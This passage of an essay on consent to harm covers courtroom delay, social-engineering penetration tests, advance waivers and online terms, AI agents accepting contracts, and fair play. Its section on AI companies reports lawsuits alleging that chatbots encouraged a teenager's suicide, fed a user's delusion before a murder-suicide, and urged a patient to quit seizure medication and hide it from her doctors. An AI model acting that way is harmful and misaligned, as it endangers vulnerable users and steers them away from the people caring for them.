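Suppose a landlord leaves a tenant's heating broken for four months. She has a just claim for $3,000 and sues him without a lawyer. The court schedules eight hearings over fifteen months, and the landlord's lawyer gets most of them postponed, usually because a witness is unavailable. Each hearing costs her a day's pay of $130, for a total of $1,040. Then she takes a job two hundred miles away. Another hearing would cost her two days' pay and a bus fare, and might also be postponed, so she settles for $500.

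The landlord has paid his lawyer $2,400, which brings his total spending to $2,900, only $100 less than the bill he wanted to avoid. That makes sense mainly because he owns sixty other flats, whose tenants now know what it is like to sue him.

She chose to sue her landlord and must have expected him to contest the claim. If his witness was really ill, she has little to complain about, since people fall ill and a court that never waited for them would make more mistakes. Honest delay is a risk of suing, roughly as a late tackle is a risk of football. But if the witness was well and the lawyer never meant to call him, she did not consent to the delay, because no sensible person would take a lawsuit as permission to wear the plaintiff down with invented excuses.

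Fried's view is the most favorable to the lawyer, at least if the lawyer told no lies and only used every postponement the rules offered, because the injustice would then be the court's fault. On Luban's view, the lawyer is helping a powerful client crush a weak one, which is a significant wrong. Dare's distinction gives the clearest answer, which is that the landlord has a legal right to a hearing with his witnesses present, but no right to keep the tenant from having a hearing at all. This is consistent with the comments to the American Bar Association's Model Rules, under which a client has no legitimate interest in profiting from improper delay.

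Spaulding's worry about ignorance has less force here than elsewhere. The lawyer may not know who broke the boiler, because the landlord blames the tenant, but he does know whether the witness is ill. So he can refuse to invent an excuse without deciding who deserves to win.

The tenant's young daughter spent the winter in the same cold flat. She was not a party to the lawsuit, so even a sound argument that her mother accepted delay would not apply to her.

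### What a plaintiff has accepted

A plaintiff who understands what suing involves has plausibly accepted what a court needs to test her claim. The other side may deny the claim, demand relevant documents, and ask her hard questions about whether her memory is reliable and her story true. She has probably also accepted that her opponent's lawyer won't do her own lawyer's work, just as Williston didn't do his opponent's. A deadline for suing is also one of the terms on which courts hear claims, but a tenant who has never heard of it can't be said to have agreed to it.

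A litigant who testifies has probably not accepted an attack on testimony that the opposing lawyer knows to be true. Experienced litigants expect such attacks, but a court could test her claim without them and would often reach a better answer. A criminal defence lawyer may still have a reason to make one if it is the only way to save an innocent client from prison, but that reason doesn't depend on the witness's consent.

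No litigant consents to perjury, forged or destroyed documents, false statements that court papers were delivered, questions meant only to humiliate her, or delays meant only to exhaust her. A plaintiff sues to have her claim decided, and all of these either corrupt the decision or prevent it.

The defendant has not consented even to the fair tactics. When the partner's lawyer spends a morning questioning her honesty, he can say that the court has to find out whether she cheated his client, and that may well justify his questions. He would need to give a similar reason to a witness who only happened to be in the office that day.

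## Organisations that hire social-engineering testers, and the employees who are deceived

A receptionist who holds the door for a tester dressed as a courier is doing her job. She has no dispute with him and has not been summoned to court, and it was her employer who agreed to the deception.

In security, *social engineering* means getting past an organisation's defences by deceiving the people who work there. Organisations hire testers to try this on their staff. In *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, Archibald and Renaud (2019) describe the aim of such a *penetration test* as finding weaknesses so that the organisation can fix them before an attacker uses them. The test may be a visit to the reception desk or a simulated phishing email, a fake message that an employer sends to its staff to see who clicks on the link.

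Before a test, the organisation signs an authorisation that sets out what the testers may do, where and when. A receptionist whom the testers lie to has not agreed to be deceived, because warning her beforehand would have spoiled the test.

### What the organisation can sign for

An organisation that authorises a test can waive only its own claims. It can let a tester walk through its offices, read its files and take up its staff's paid time. It can't permit entry to a building that someone else controls, and this limit was the central issue in a case in Iowa.

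In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security company Coalfire to test the security of the state's courts. The main account of what followed is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing for the two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, in their later lawsuit. According to this filing, written rules allowed them to enter three buildings by stealth, including the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. The Judicial Branch did not want the local police to know in advance, and gave the men a letter to show anyone who caught them.

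Shortly after midnight on 11 September, the two men set off the courthouse alarm and waited. Six officers came, read the letter, telephoned one of the officials who had signed it, and told the men they could go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and said the building belonged to the county, not the courts. Within ten minutes his deputies had arrested both men for burglary. They spent about 20 hours in jail, and a magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known who had hired them. The filing gives one side of a dispute, although it relies heavily on police camera footage.

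The sheriff's objection had some merit. According to the Associated Press (2019), a law firm hired by the Iowa Supreme Court to investigate found that the courts seemed to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, but that it was unclear whether this extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The firm also found the contract ambiguous. Court administrators had at first said that they hired Coalfire to test electronic access to records, not "forced entry into a building", according to an earlier Associated Press report (2019). No lawyer for the courts had reviewed the agreement, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. So it was doubtful whether the Judicial Branch could permit anyone to enter the whole building at night, and there was some dispute about whether it had meant to. The chief justice apologised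 to legislators and banned physical break-ins from future tests.

The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass and eventually dropped them, and in January 2026 the men settled their lawsuit against the county and the sheriff for $600,000. According to the men's lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the defendants agreed to pay in return for the end of the lawsuit. The settlement does not confirm that the men's work was authorised, although De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) say it does in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*. No court decided whose permission the testers needed. The county may have feared that a jury would find the arrest unreasonable, and the arrest could have been unreasonable even if the letter was worthless.

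If the courts did lack authority, the county's complaint was mainly against the court officials. The testers had a signed letter, and the official on the telephone stood by it. Like a guest whose host turns out to be only the house-sitter, they would have had no permission to be there, but it would be harsh to blame them.

The deputies had grounds for complaint no matter who controlled the courthouse. The Iowa Legislature's *Legal Update* (2019) reports that in neighbouring Polk County, whose buildings Coalfire also tested, deputies answering an alarm would normally go in assuming a crime might be under way, and that organisers would normally tell the sheriff about a test so that nobody gets hurt. Keeping the test secret endangered the officers without their consent, as well as the testers, who had accepted the risk.

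### Consenting on an employee's behalf

Even if the receptionist's employer controls its building, it does not follow that the employer can consent for her. One person can consent for another who has authorised it, as when a patient appoints a relative to decide about her treatment. But the receptionist, who acts for the company when she admits a courier, never appointed the company to act for her. A trade union has a better claim to consent for employees, because its members authorise it to bargain on their behalf. If it had asked them first, it might fairly say that they had accepted social-engineering tests.

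The employer might argue instead that it doesn't need the employee's consent, because the tester took nothing of hers. He wanted to get through the company's door, and she was minding it for the company. Restaurants use much the same reasoning when they send an inspector posing as a customer, and he doesn't seem to wrong the waiter. Anyone who takes a job agrees that the employer may check how they do it.

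This argument works well for the tester's entry through the door, but less well for the lie the tester told the employee. When a thief tricks a cashier into opening the till, he wrongs the shop's owner by taking the money, and it is natural to think he also wrongs the cashier by using her to get it. Even if the owner forgave the theft, the cashier would still have a complaint, though perhaps a minor one.

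An employment contract could also cover the lie if it were specific enough. The players of Liar, Liar showed that people can consent to deception without knowing which statements will be false, so the employer can keep the date of a test secret. But the contract would have to tell a new receptionist plainly that testers will sometimes lie to her at work, and roughly what about. A clause about "cooperating with security measures" would be too vague. Even a plain clause is weak evidence of consent if she needed the job and couldn't have the clause removed. The employer may still be able to rely on assumption of risk, which doesn't require her agreement. If she knew about the tests, took the job anyway and risked only being briefly flustered, it seems fair for her to bear that loss.

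An employer may test whether a receptionist checks visitors, because she took a job that includes checking them. But it has no authority to let a tester exploit her savings, her health or her family, which have nothing to do with that job. For example, it could not permit a tester to frighten her about her children to get past the desk.

### The standard for deceiving research subjects

Scientists who deceive people in experiments have a similar difficulty, since subjects who know about the deception behave differently. Under American federal rules, a review board may waive consent only if the study carries minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Minimal risk means roughly the risks of everyday life. Where appropriate, the researchers must also debrief subjects by giving them the relevant information afterwards.

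An employer that tests its own staff for its own purposes doesn't usually have to meet this standard. For example, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. The staff knew that they would get fake phishing emails but not when, and the hospital assured them that the results would not affect their employment. Most of those who clicked on a link saw a page that told them about the test. About a fifth of the staff were in a control group and saw only an error message if they clicked. The hospital did no other debriefing, so these people may never have learned which email was fake.

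The hospital's security, legal and compliance teams approved the project. The university's review board decided that it was not human-subjects research because the data already existed and were anonymous. Ho and colleagues argue that their analysis posed minimal risk, since the employees were getting the emails anyway. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it doesn't show that the hospital was justified in sending the emails.

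Employers can reply that staff differ from research subjects, who owe the researcher nothing. A nurse already has a duty to look after the hospital's computers, because her patients' records are on them. This may excuse the hospital from asking for her consent each time, but not from keeping the risk low or telling her afterwards, which need not spoil the test. It is also much harder for a nurse to give up her job than for a volunteer to leave a laboratory.

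### What the deception achieves

If an employer justifies a test by its benefit to patients and colleagues, rather than by the employee's consent, the test has to do some good. Ho and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether phishing tests do. In their study, a hospital randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The control group got no training. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a lesson about phishing. Depending on the group, the lesson was a page to read or a set of questions, and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had fooled them.

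The trained groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email made far more difference. A message about a suspended Outlook account drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, but one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent, and on that one the control group did about as well as the trained groups. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual course didn't seem to help, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

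One reason is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed a lesson that included questions were 19 per cent less likely to be fooled later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

These results come from one hospital system and measure clicks, not stolen passwords or how quickly staff raised the alarm. But they are consistent with an earlier trial of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which Ho and colleagues say found no benefit from such training and some sign of harm. Dawkins and Haney, in *Beyond the Click*, still call the subject hotly debated.

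On this evidence, the hospital can't claim that deceiving a nurse taught her much. It has a better case if it says it wanted to know how exposed it was. It learned that most of its staff would click sooner or later, which is a good reason to spend money on technical defences, as Ho and colleagues suggest. But measuring exposure is a reason to test a sample of the staff occasionally, and gives little support to sending everybody a fake email every month for years once the hospital knows the answer.

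The results also make it hard to justify disciplining an employee for a single click, because her clicking may have depended on whether she got the email about Outlook or the one about her holidays.

### The false Christmas bonus

In December 2020, during the pandemic, the internet company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a holiday bonus of $650. About 500 people responded. Two days later the company told them they had failed a phishing test and would have to repeat their security training. When the story became public, many people were angry, and GoDaddy apologised.

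The defence of such a test is that it is realistic. Real attackers do promise money, benefits and promotions, as InGuardians' *Ethics and Social Engineering Exercises* points out, and staff who have only seen dull fakes may not be ready for a tempting one. The holiday-policy email at UC San Diego Health gives this some support. But a criminal's willingness to raise false hopes doesn't entitle an employer to do so. GoDaddy's staff had particular reason to believe the message, because their employer decides whether they get a bonus and they have to be able to trust what it tells them about their pay. A company can let testers misuse its own name, but it can't consent on behalf of an employee who had already planned to spend the $650 on her children's presents. Social-Engineer's *Social Engineering Code of Ethics* asks practitioners to "leave others feeling better for having met you", which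 GoDaddy's test plainly didn't do.

### When the employee has a complaint

A receptionist deceived by a social-engineering tester has no serious complaint if her employer had warned her that testers might lie to her at work, the lie concerned only her job, and it caused her no more than brief embarrassment. Somebody should also have explained the test to her soon afterwards, and nobody should have punished her for being deceived. If only the warning was missing, she has a small complaint that an apology would probably settle.

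A company that pays a tester to try to get in can't complain when he succeeds. But if the test exploited an employee's worries about her pay, health or family, or if her manager used the result against her after promising not to, the company's authorisation doesn't remove her grounds for complaint. She can complain to the company, which ordered the lie, and to the tester, who chose to tell it and could have turned down that part of the work.

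A tester can do a good deal to protect the employees he deceives. He can report that the front desk let him in without naming the receptionist. If the company has only one receptionist, that won't hide her identity, so he would have to get the company to agree before the test that nobody will be disciplined for believing him.

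## Advance waivers and online terms

An employer who plans to send testers in disguise can say so clearly in the receptionist's contract, and she might read it. People who open accounts online also get a contract, but it is usually thousands of words long, and by ticking a box they often promise not to complain about future harms.

### Permission, release and a promise not to sue

Suppose a woman books a lesson at a climbing centre. She consents to the instructor grabbing her harness and hauling her off the ground, which would be an assault if a stranger did it. Later the instructor looks at his phone and lets the rope run, and she breaks her ankle. If she then signs away her claim in return for £3,000 from the centre, lawyers call this a *release*. If instead she ticked a box when she booked, agreeing never to sue the centre for any injury, however it happened, she gave an *advance waiver*.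 An advance waiver is a much weaker answer to her complaint than consent or a release would be.

She knew which bone was broken and roughly how much work she would miss when she signed the release, so she could judge whether £3,000 was enough, but when she ticked the box she didn't know whether she would suffer a bruise or a broken neck, or how.

She also had no reason to want the carelessness that injured her. A boxer's opponent is supposed to punch him, but looking at a phone is not part of an instructor's job in a climbing lesson. It is hard to read the box as permission for that, since she was paying him to hold the rope. At most she gave up the remedy and kept the right to his attention. In that case he still wronged her, and she can fairly demand an apology even if she can't demand money.

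The waiver may also increase the risk it covers, because a centre that never pays for accidents has less reason to spend money on preventing them. A patient's consent to surgery, by contrast, doesn't make the operation more dangerous.

Advance waivers of claims for careless harm can still be reasonable. Offshore oil companies and their contractors commonly sign "knock-for-knock" agreements, under which each firm pays for injuries to its own workers and damage to its own equipment, whoever was at fault. Both sides give up similar claims, have lawyers, and can insure against losses they know they will have to bear, and the climber had none of these advantages.

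In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), Joel Feinberg distinguished waiving a right from giving it up for good. He thought that even if the right to life is inalienable, so that nobody can permanently surrender it, a dying patient can still waive it by asking a doctor to end his life. In Feinberg's view, the patient is then exercising his right by deciding how to use it.

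A promise never to sue is somewhere between waiving a right and giving it up for good. It covers only one company, so a climber who makes one keeps her claims against everybody else. But she can't change her mind after she falls, whereas a patient can tell a surgeon to stop before the operation begins. Someone who opens an account at 19 and uses it for thirty years, under terms that cover every future use, comes close to giving up a right against that company for good.

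### What people agree to when they don't read the terms

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how closely people read such terms. They asked 543 American students to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. At normal speed, its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read and its terms of service 15 to 17 minutes. Students could skip the privacy policy, and 74 per cent did. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent accepted them.

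One clause required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and another let NameDrop share their data with employers and the National Security Agency. The researchers report that 98 per cent of the students missed these clauses. They counted a clause as missed if a student didn't mention it when asked about concerns, so some students may have noticed the clause about the child and taken it for a joke. Students signing up for a study also have little at stake, but real shoppers rarely read the terms either. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

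The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had already accepted that nobody agrees to these clauses one by one. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that a buyer specifically agrees to the few terms she bargained over, such as the price, and to the general type of deal. She also gives a *blanket assent* to "any not unreasonable or indecent terms the seller may have on his form", provided they don't undermine what she bargained for.

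This describes many transactions well. A hotel guest who hasn't read the terms can't complain that checkout is at eleven, because she knew the hotel would have some such rule and was content to let it choose. But her agreement can't settle which terms are unreasonable. A court that enforces the checkout time and strikes out the clause about the first-born child is relying mostly on the fairness of the terms.

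Companies have also invoked blanket assent in disputes far removed from the service the person agreed to use. In 2024 Disney asked a Florida court to send a widower's lawsuit to private arbitration. His wife had died of an allergic reaction after a meal at a Disney resort, and Disney relied partly on terms he had accepted when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It withdrew the request after a public outcry.

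Margaret Jane Radin rejects blanket assent in *Boilerplate* (2013). She argues that people who don't know a clause exists haven't consented to it, and that courts weaken the idea of agreement when they call this agreement. Her second objection is that legislatures and courts give people the right to sue those who injure them, and firms then cancel that right for millions of customers by copying a form. If one climber gives up her right to sue, courts still hear about careless instructors from other people, but they hear very little once every climbing centre uses the same form. Radin would therefore judge a clause by how important the right is, how good the consent was and how widely the clause has spread.

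Radin and Llewellyn disagree less about injuries than about terms in general. A waiver of every claim against a careless instructor plausibly undermines the bargain for a lesson, so it could fail Llewellyn's test. For late fees and opening hours, Llewellyn's account seems better than Radin's, because most people don't mind what the form contains on these points.

A common defence of such terms is that they lower prices for everybody. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v Shute* (1991), the US Supreme Court enforced a clause that required an injured passenger from Washington State to sue in Florida. It reasoned that passengers benefit from such clauses through lower fares, though it gave no figures.

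Whether customers gain from a waiver depends on what the company does once it is safe from lawsuits. Suppose the climbing centre has 10,000 customers a year and spends £15,000 on a second member of staff to check ropes. Six customers are still injured through carelessness, and the centre pays each of them £10,000 for their losses. Together these costs come to £75,000, or £7.50 a customer. Now the centre introduces a waiver, stops the checks and passes on the whole saving. Everyone pays £7.50 less, but ten people are injured instead of six, and those ten bear the £100,000 loss themselves. That loss averages £10 a customer, so the customers are worse off overall.

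The centre might keep the checks anyway to protect its reputation, in which case customers would lose £6 on average and save £6 on the price. Some might sensibly prefer the lower price, particularly if they already have insurance. But the centre has no reason to offer good terms if customers never look at them.

### Waivers that courts and legislatures refuse

When Hugo Tunkl was admitted to a university hospital in Los Angeles, he signed a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence as long as it had chosen them carefully. There was evidence that he was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. In *Tunkl v Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release.

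The court could have relied on Tunkl's condition, but it gave reasons that would apply to a patient who had read every word. It listed features that make such a release invalid, and said that not all of them need be present:

- The business is of a kind suitable for public regulation.
- It provides a service of great public importance, often a necessity.
- It offers the service to any member of the public who qualifies.
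- Its customers need the service so much that they have little power to bargain.
- It uses a standard form and doesn't let them pay more to keep their protection.
- It has control over their person or property, so they depend on its care.

A hospital has all these features. A climbing centre controls its customers' ropes but doesn't supply a necessity, and Californian courts often enforce releases for sport and recreation. But a release can't cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. The court held this in *City of Santa Barbara v Superior Court* (2007), where a disabled 14-year-old girl had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release.

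Britain has a simpler rule. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies the same rule to traders dealing with consumers. The 2015 Act also provides that a customer doesn't voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to such a term or knowing about it. So a British climber who read the waiver and ticked the box could still sue if negligence caused her ankle injury.

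Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer may not limit liability to a client for future malpractice unless another lawyer represents the client in making the agreement. To settle an existing malpractice claim with an unrepresented client, the lawyer need only advise the client in writing to get independent advice and allow time for it. The rule is stricter for future claims, as one would expect if the problem with advance waivers is that clients do not know what they are giving up.

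Whether clients can waive conflicts of interest in advance is less settled. Large law firms often ask new clients to agree that the firm may later act against them for somebody else. Under the commentary to the Model Rules, a general, open-ended waiver of this kind is ordinarily ineffective, but an experienced client advised by a separate lawyer may give a valid one, especially for unrelated matters. In *Sheppard Mullin v J-M Manufacturing* (2018), the Supreme Court of California held a broad waiver signed by a substantial company ineffective because the firm hadn't told the company that it was already working for one of its opponents.

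The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products will matter most for software. Under it, companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. The 1985 directive had a similar bar, but the new one expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, so claimants will rely on their own country's version. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

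### AI companies and their terms

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In its answer that November, OpenAI used its terms in two ways. Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, reports that it cited a clause limiting its liability, under which use of the service is "at your sole risk". OpenAI also said that Adam had broken the rules. According to PolitiFact, it said that its terms prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, and that he had shown risk factors long before he began using it.

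Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Only the clause about sole risk is a waiver, and it has most of the usual weaknesses of waivers. A boy who signs up for help with his homework doesn't imagine the risks he is supposedly accepting. Adam was also a minor, and in American law minors can generally cancel their contracts. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. If he had none, the company is relying on a contract that its own rules didn't allow him to make.

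The claim that Adam broke the rules is closer to forfeiture. But an attacker who forfeits his right not to be hurt in self-defence is threatening someone else, and Adam was threatening only himself. A rule against discussing suicide presumably exists to protect users like him, so breaking it can hardly cancel the company's duty to protect them. The rule also suggests that OpenAI foresaw such conversations, which makes it harder to call them unforeseeable misuse. OpenAI could argue more strongly, and without relying on a contract, that his conduct is evidence of what caused his death and how much the company could have done to prevent it.

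As of mid-October 2026, no published ruling seems to have decided whether the terms are a defence in the Raine case. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had agreed to coordinate 12 such suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes later suits, including four from 14 October that the lawyers who filed them expect to be added to the same proceeding.

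The earlier case of *Garcia v Character Technologies* didn't resolve the matter either. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the judge let most of her claims go ahead and, at that stage, rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected it. Dawn reported that the parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, along with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

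In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), a mother in one of the Texas cases gave a US Senate subcommittee her side of the dispute. She said that Character.AI forced the family into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100. By then he was living in a residential treatment centre. A $100 cap might be reasonable for a lost chat history, but nobody would knowingly accept it for harm this serious.

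Minors can't always disown a contract so easily. In *E.K.D. v Facebook* (2012), a federal court in Illinois held that children who went on using Facebook couldn't reject its clause about where to sue while keeping the benefits of the site. That may be fair for a choice of court, but it would be a poor reason to hold a child to a $100 limit on damages for a serious injury.

### Terms that an AI agent accepts

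Suppose the climber tells an AI agent to book her lesson, and the agent ticks the box without her ever seeing the waiver. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 American model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets programs ("electronic agents") form contracts even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. Its drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but they expected that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. A federal statute of 2000 also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind.

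So in America she has probably made a contract with the centre. A court might still refuse to enforce the waiver, just as it might if she had ticked the box herself.

The moral argument is less favourable to the centre. The receptionist never appointed her employer to consent to a tester's lies for her, whereas the climber did appoint her agent, but only to book a lesson. A friend booking it for her could accept the cancellation fee, but would surely call her before signing away her right to compensation for a broken neck. If the centre can tell that a program ticked the box, it has little reason to think that she approved the waiver, and it could easily ask her to confirm.

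It would be unfair to let her disown everything the agent accepted. Sellers would either stop dealing with agents or pay for the mistakes of customers who gave careless instructions. Llewellyn's idea of blanket assent fits this situation quite well, since anyone who delegates a booking expects the usual terms to come with it.

An agent could do better than the students who joined NameDrop, because it can read the whole document in seconds. If it tells its user that she would be giving up her right to sue over an injury, and she tells it to go ahead, she has understood more than almost anyone who ticks the box in person. If it reads the clause and doesn't mention it, the law may treat the agent's knowledge as hers, but she still hasn't knowingly agreed to the clause.

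Website terms can also expose companies to legal claims when they send automated programs to collect data. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) describes a September 2026 ruling that let Reddit pursue its claim that Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement by scraping its pages. Anthropic had argued that copyright law displaced the claim, so the ruling doesn't settle when a program's visit binds the person who sent it to a site's terms.

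### Strangers to the contract, and heirs

A contract normally binds only the people who made it, a rule lawyers call *privity*. If the climber falls on a boy standing below, her waiver doesn't affect his claim against the centre, because she and the centre had no power to give up his rights.

Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two cases in which the rule matters. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was spying on him. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and her estate is suing it in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, for reasons unrelated to the terms. Even if Soelberg accepted every risk of using ChatGPT, he could not accept those risks on his mother's behalf.

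A waiver doesn't protect a company against people who have no contract with it, so the company needs another defence when they sue. Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that OpenAI, sued by a woman over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

State governments aren't parties to online terms either. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. The US Supreme Court decided a similar question in *EEOC v Waffle House* (2002), holding that a worker's agreement to arbitrate didn't stop a federal agency from suing his employer over its treatment of him.

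It is disputed whether a waiver binds relatives who sue over a death. They may bring two kinds of claim. In a *survival action*, the estate takes over the dead person's claim, with any weaknesses it had. In a *wrongful death* action, relatives claim for their own losses.

Courts disagree about whether a waiver signed by someone who later dies defeats the family's own claim over the death. In *Madison v Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old had drowned on a scuba course in California after signing a release. The court accepted that he couldn't sign away his parents' claim, but held that by accepting the risk he had freed the organisers from their duty of care towards him, so his parents had no grounds to sue. In *Gershon v Regency Diving Center* (2004), a New Jersey court let the family of another diver who had signed a similar release sue over the death, because they had never signed anything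 themselves.

Permitting an act is different from giving up a remedy. A boxer permits fair punches, so if one kills him, his opponent has wronged nobody and his widow has no complaint against the opponent. But if the diver gave up only his power to sue, the organisers still had a duty to look after him. If they failed in that duty, they wrongfully caused his parents' loss. The New Jersey result then seems right, unless a diver really means to let his instructors be careless.

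Adam Raine's parents are suing both as individuals and as his successors, according to the *First Amended Complaint*. The clause about sole risk could at most affect the claims they bring as his successors. The same question may arise over an adult who could make a binding contract. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, who was 31, have sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the drug that controlled her seizures and urged her to hide the withdrawal from her doctors. OpenAI hadn't yet answered in court, but said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

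## Fair play: whether benefiting from a practice removes a complaint against it

People who never agreed to a practice may still be told that they can't complain when it harms them, because they also benefit from it. A candidate whose opponent smears her owes her chance of office to the same electoral system, and a defendant under hostile questioning has had the protection of the courts for years. Benefit alone is a poor reason to put up with harm, since someone who returns your lost umbrella does not gain a right to harm you. The *principle of fair play* provides a better reason, which is that other people accept burdens to keep the practice going.

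### The fare-dodger

H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their liberty, those who have followed the rules have a right that those who benefited from their doing so follow them too. John Rawls, in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964), added that a person is bound only if the scheme is just and they have accepted its benefits.

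*Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi 2018) introduces the principle with the standard example of a railway without ticket barriers. Suppose that 10,000 passengers a day each pay £3 at a machine, and that the £30,000 covers the cost of the trains. If one passenger stops paying but keeps riding, the railway collects £29,997 and the trains run as before. She does nobody noticeable harm, but the other passengers have a complaint against her because she can ride only because they pay, and she exempts herself from paying.

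Tosi draws five conditions from Hart and Rawls, which he considers jointly necessary and sufficient for such an obligation:

- The scheme has rules, which its members regard as binding and not merely as a description of what people usually do.
- The scheme is reasonably just, and it shares its benefits and burdens fairly.
- Cooperating costs each member something, or at least restricts their liberty.
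- The person gets a benefit from the scheme.
- She accepts that benefit voluntarily.

Jiafeng Zhu argues that a fare-dodger tacitly consents to pay by boarding, just as a diner consents to pay by ordering a meal. Tosi replies that a fare-dodger who walks straight past the ticket machines shows about as clearly as anyone could that she does not agree to pay. If even that counted as consent, it would be nearly impossible to refuse. So fair play can bind people who have plainly not consented, which is why it interests anyone who wants to justify harm to unwilling people.

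The obligation is also quite specific. The fare-dodger can't settle her debt by picking up £3 worth of litter, although Zhu thinks fair play leaves people free to choose how they repay. Tosi compares the obligation to a contract. A builder who has agreed to mend your roof can't paint your fence instead and say the work is worth the same.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick attacked the principle with a story about a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. The neighbours assign everyone, including you, a day to run the broadcasts, playing records and telling amusing stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought it obvious that you don't have to give up your day, and that people can't hand out benefits and then demand something in return.

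In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons answered that the neighbour has received the benefit but not accepted it. To accept a benefit, a person must either have tried to get it and succeeded, or have taken it willingly and knowingly. The fare-dodger accepts a benefit because she chooses to board the train, whereas the broadcasts reach the neighbour whatever the neighbour does. This distinction protects the principle from the objection but makes it much narrower. Simmons thought that most citizens receive the benefits of government without accepting them, so they owe it little on grounds of fair play.

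Two later philosophers tried to show that receiving a benefit is sometimes enough to create an obligation to contribute. Richard Arneson, in *The Principle of Fairness and Free-Rider Problems* (1982), pointed out that nobody can accept or refuse some goods, such as national defence, because everyone in the area gets them. He held that people owe their share of the cost of such a good if it is worth that cost to each of them, the burdens are fairly divided, and private rewards are not a practical way to attract contributors. George Klosko, in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), argued that if nobody could live an acceptable life without a good, such as physical security, we can presume that people want it and they owe their share.

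Neither view obliges Nozick's neighbour, who may well prefer a free day to a year of records and can live without them. Tosi also thinks receiving a benefit can sometimes be enough, but he defends the version that requires acceptance. He treats acceptance as an attitude: the person welcomes the benefit, knows the rules, and gains enough to make following them worthwhile. On that account, a neighbour who loves the broadcasts might owe a day.

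These writers all argue about who has a duty to contribute, and none tries to show that contributors may harm the people who benefit.

### From a duty to a permission

Applbaum uses the principle for exactly this purpose, and says that he is using it in a new way. He wants it to establish a permission that would not otherwise exist, so that players in some games may deceive, coerce or even physically hurt one another. His opening chapter announces necessary and sufficient conditions for such a permission but does not list them. The following reconstruction combines his summary with the usual conditions for fair play, so its details should not count as his:

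1. This practice is a fair scheme that benefits everyone who takes part in it.
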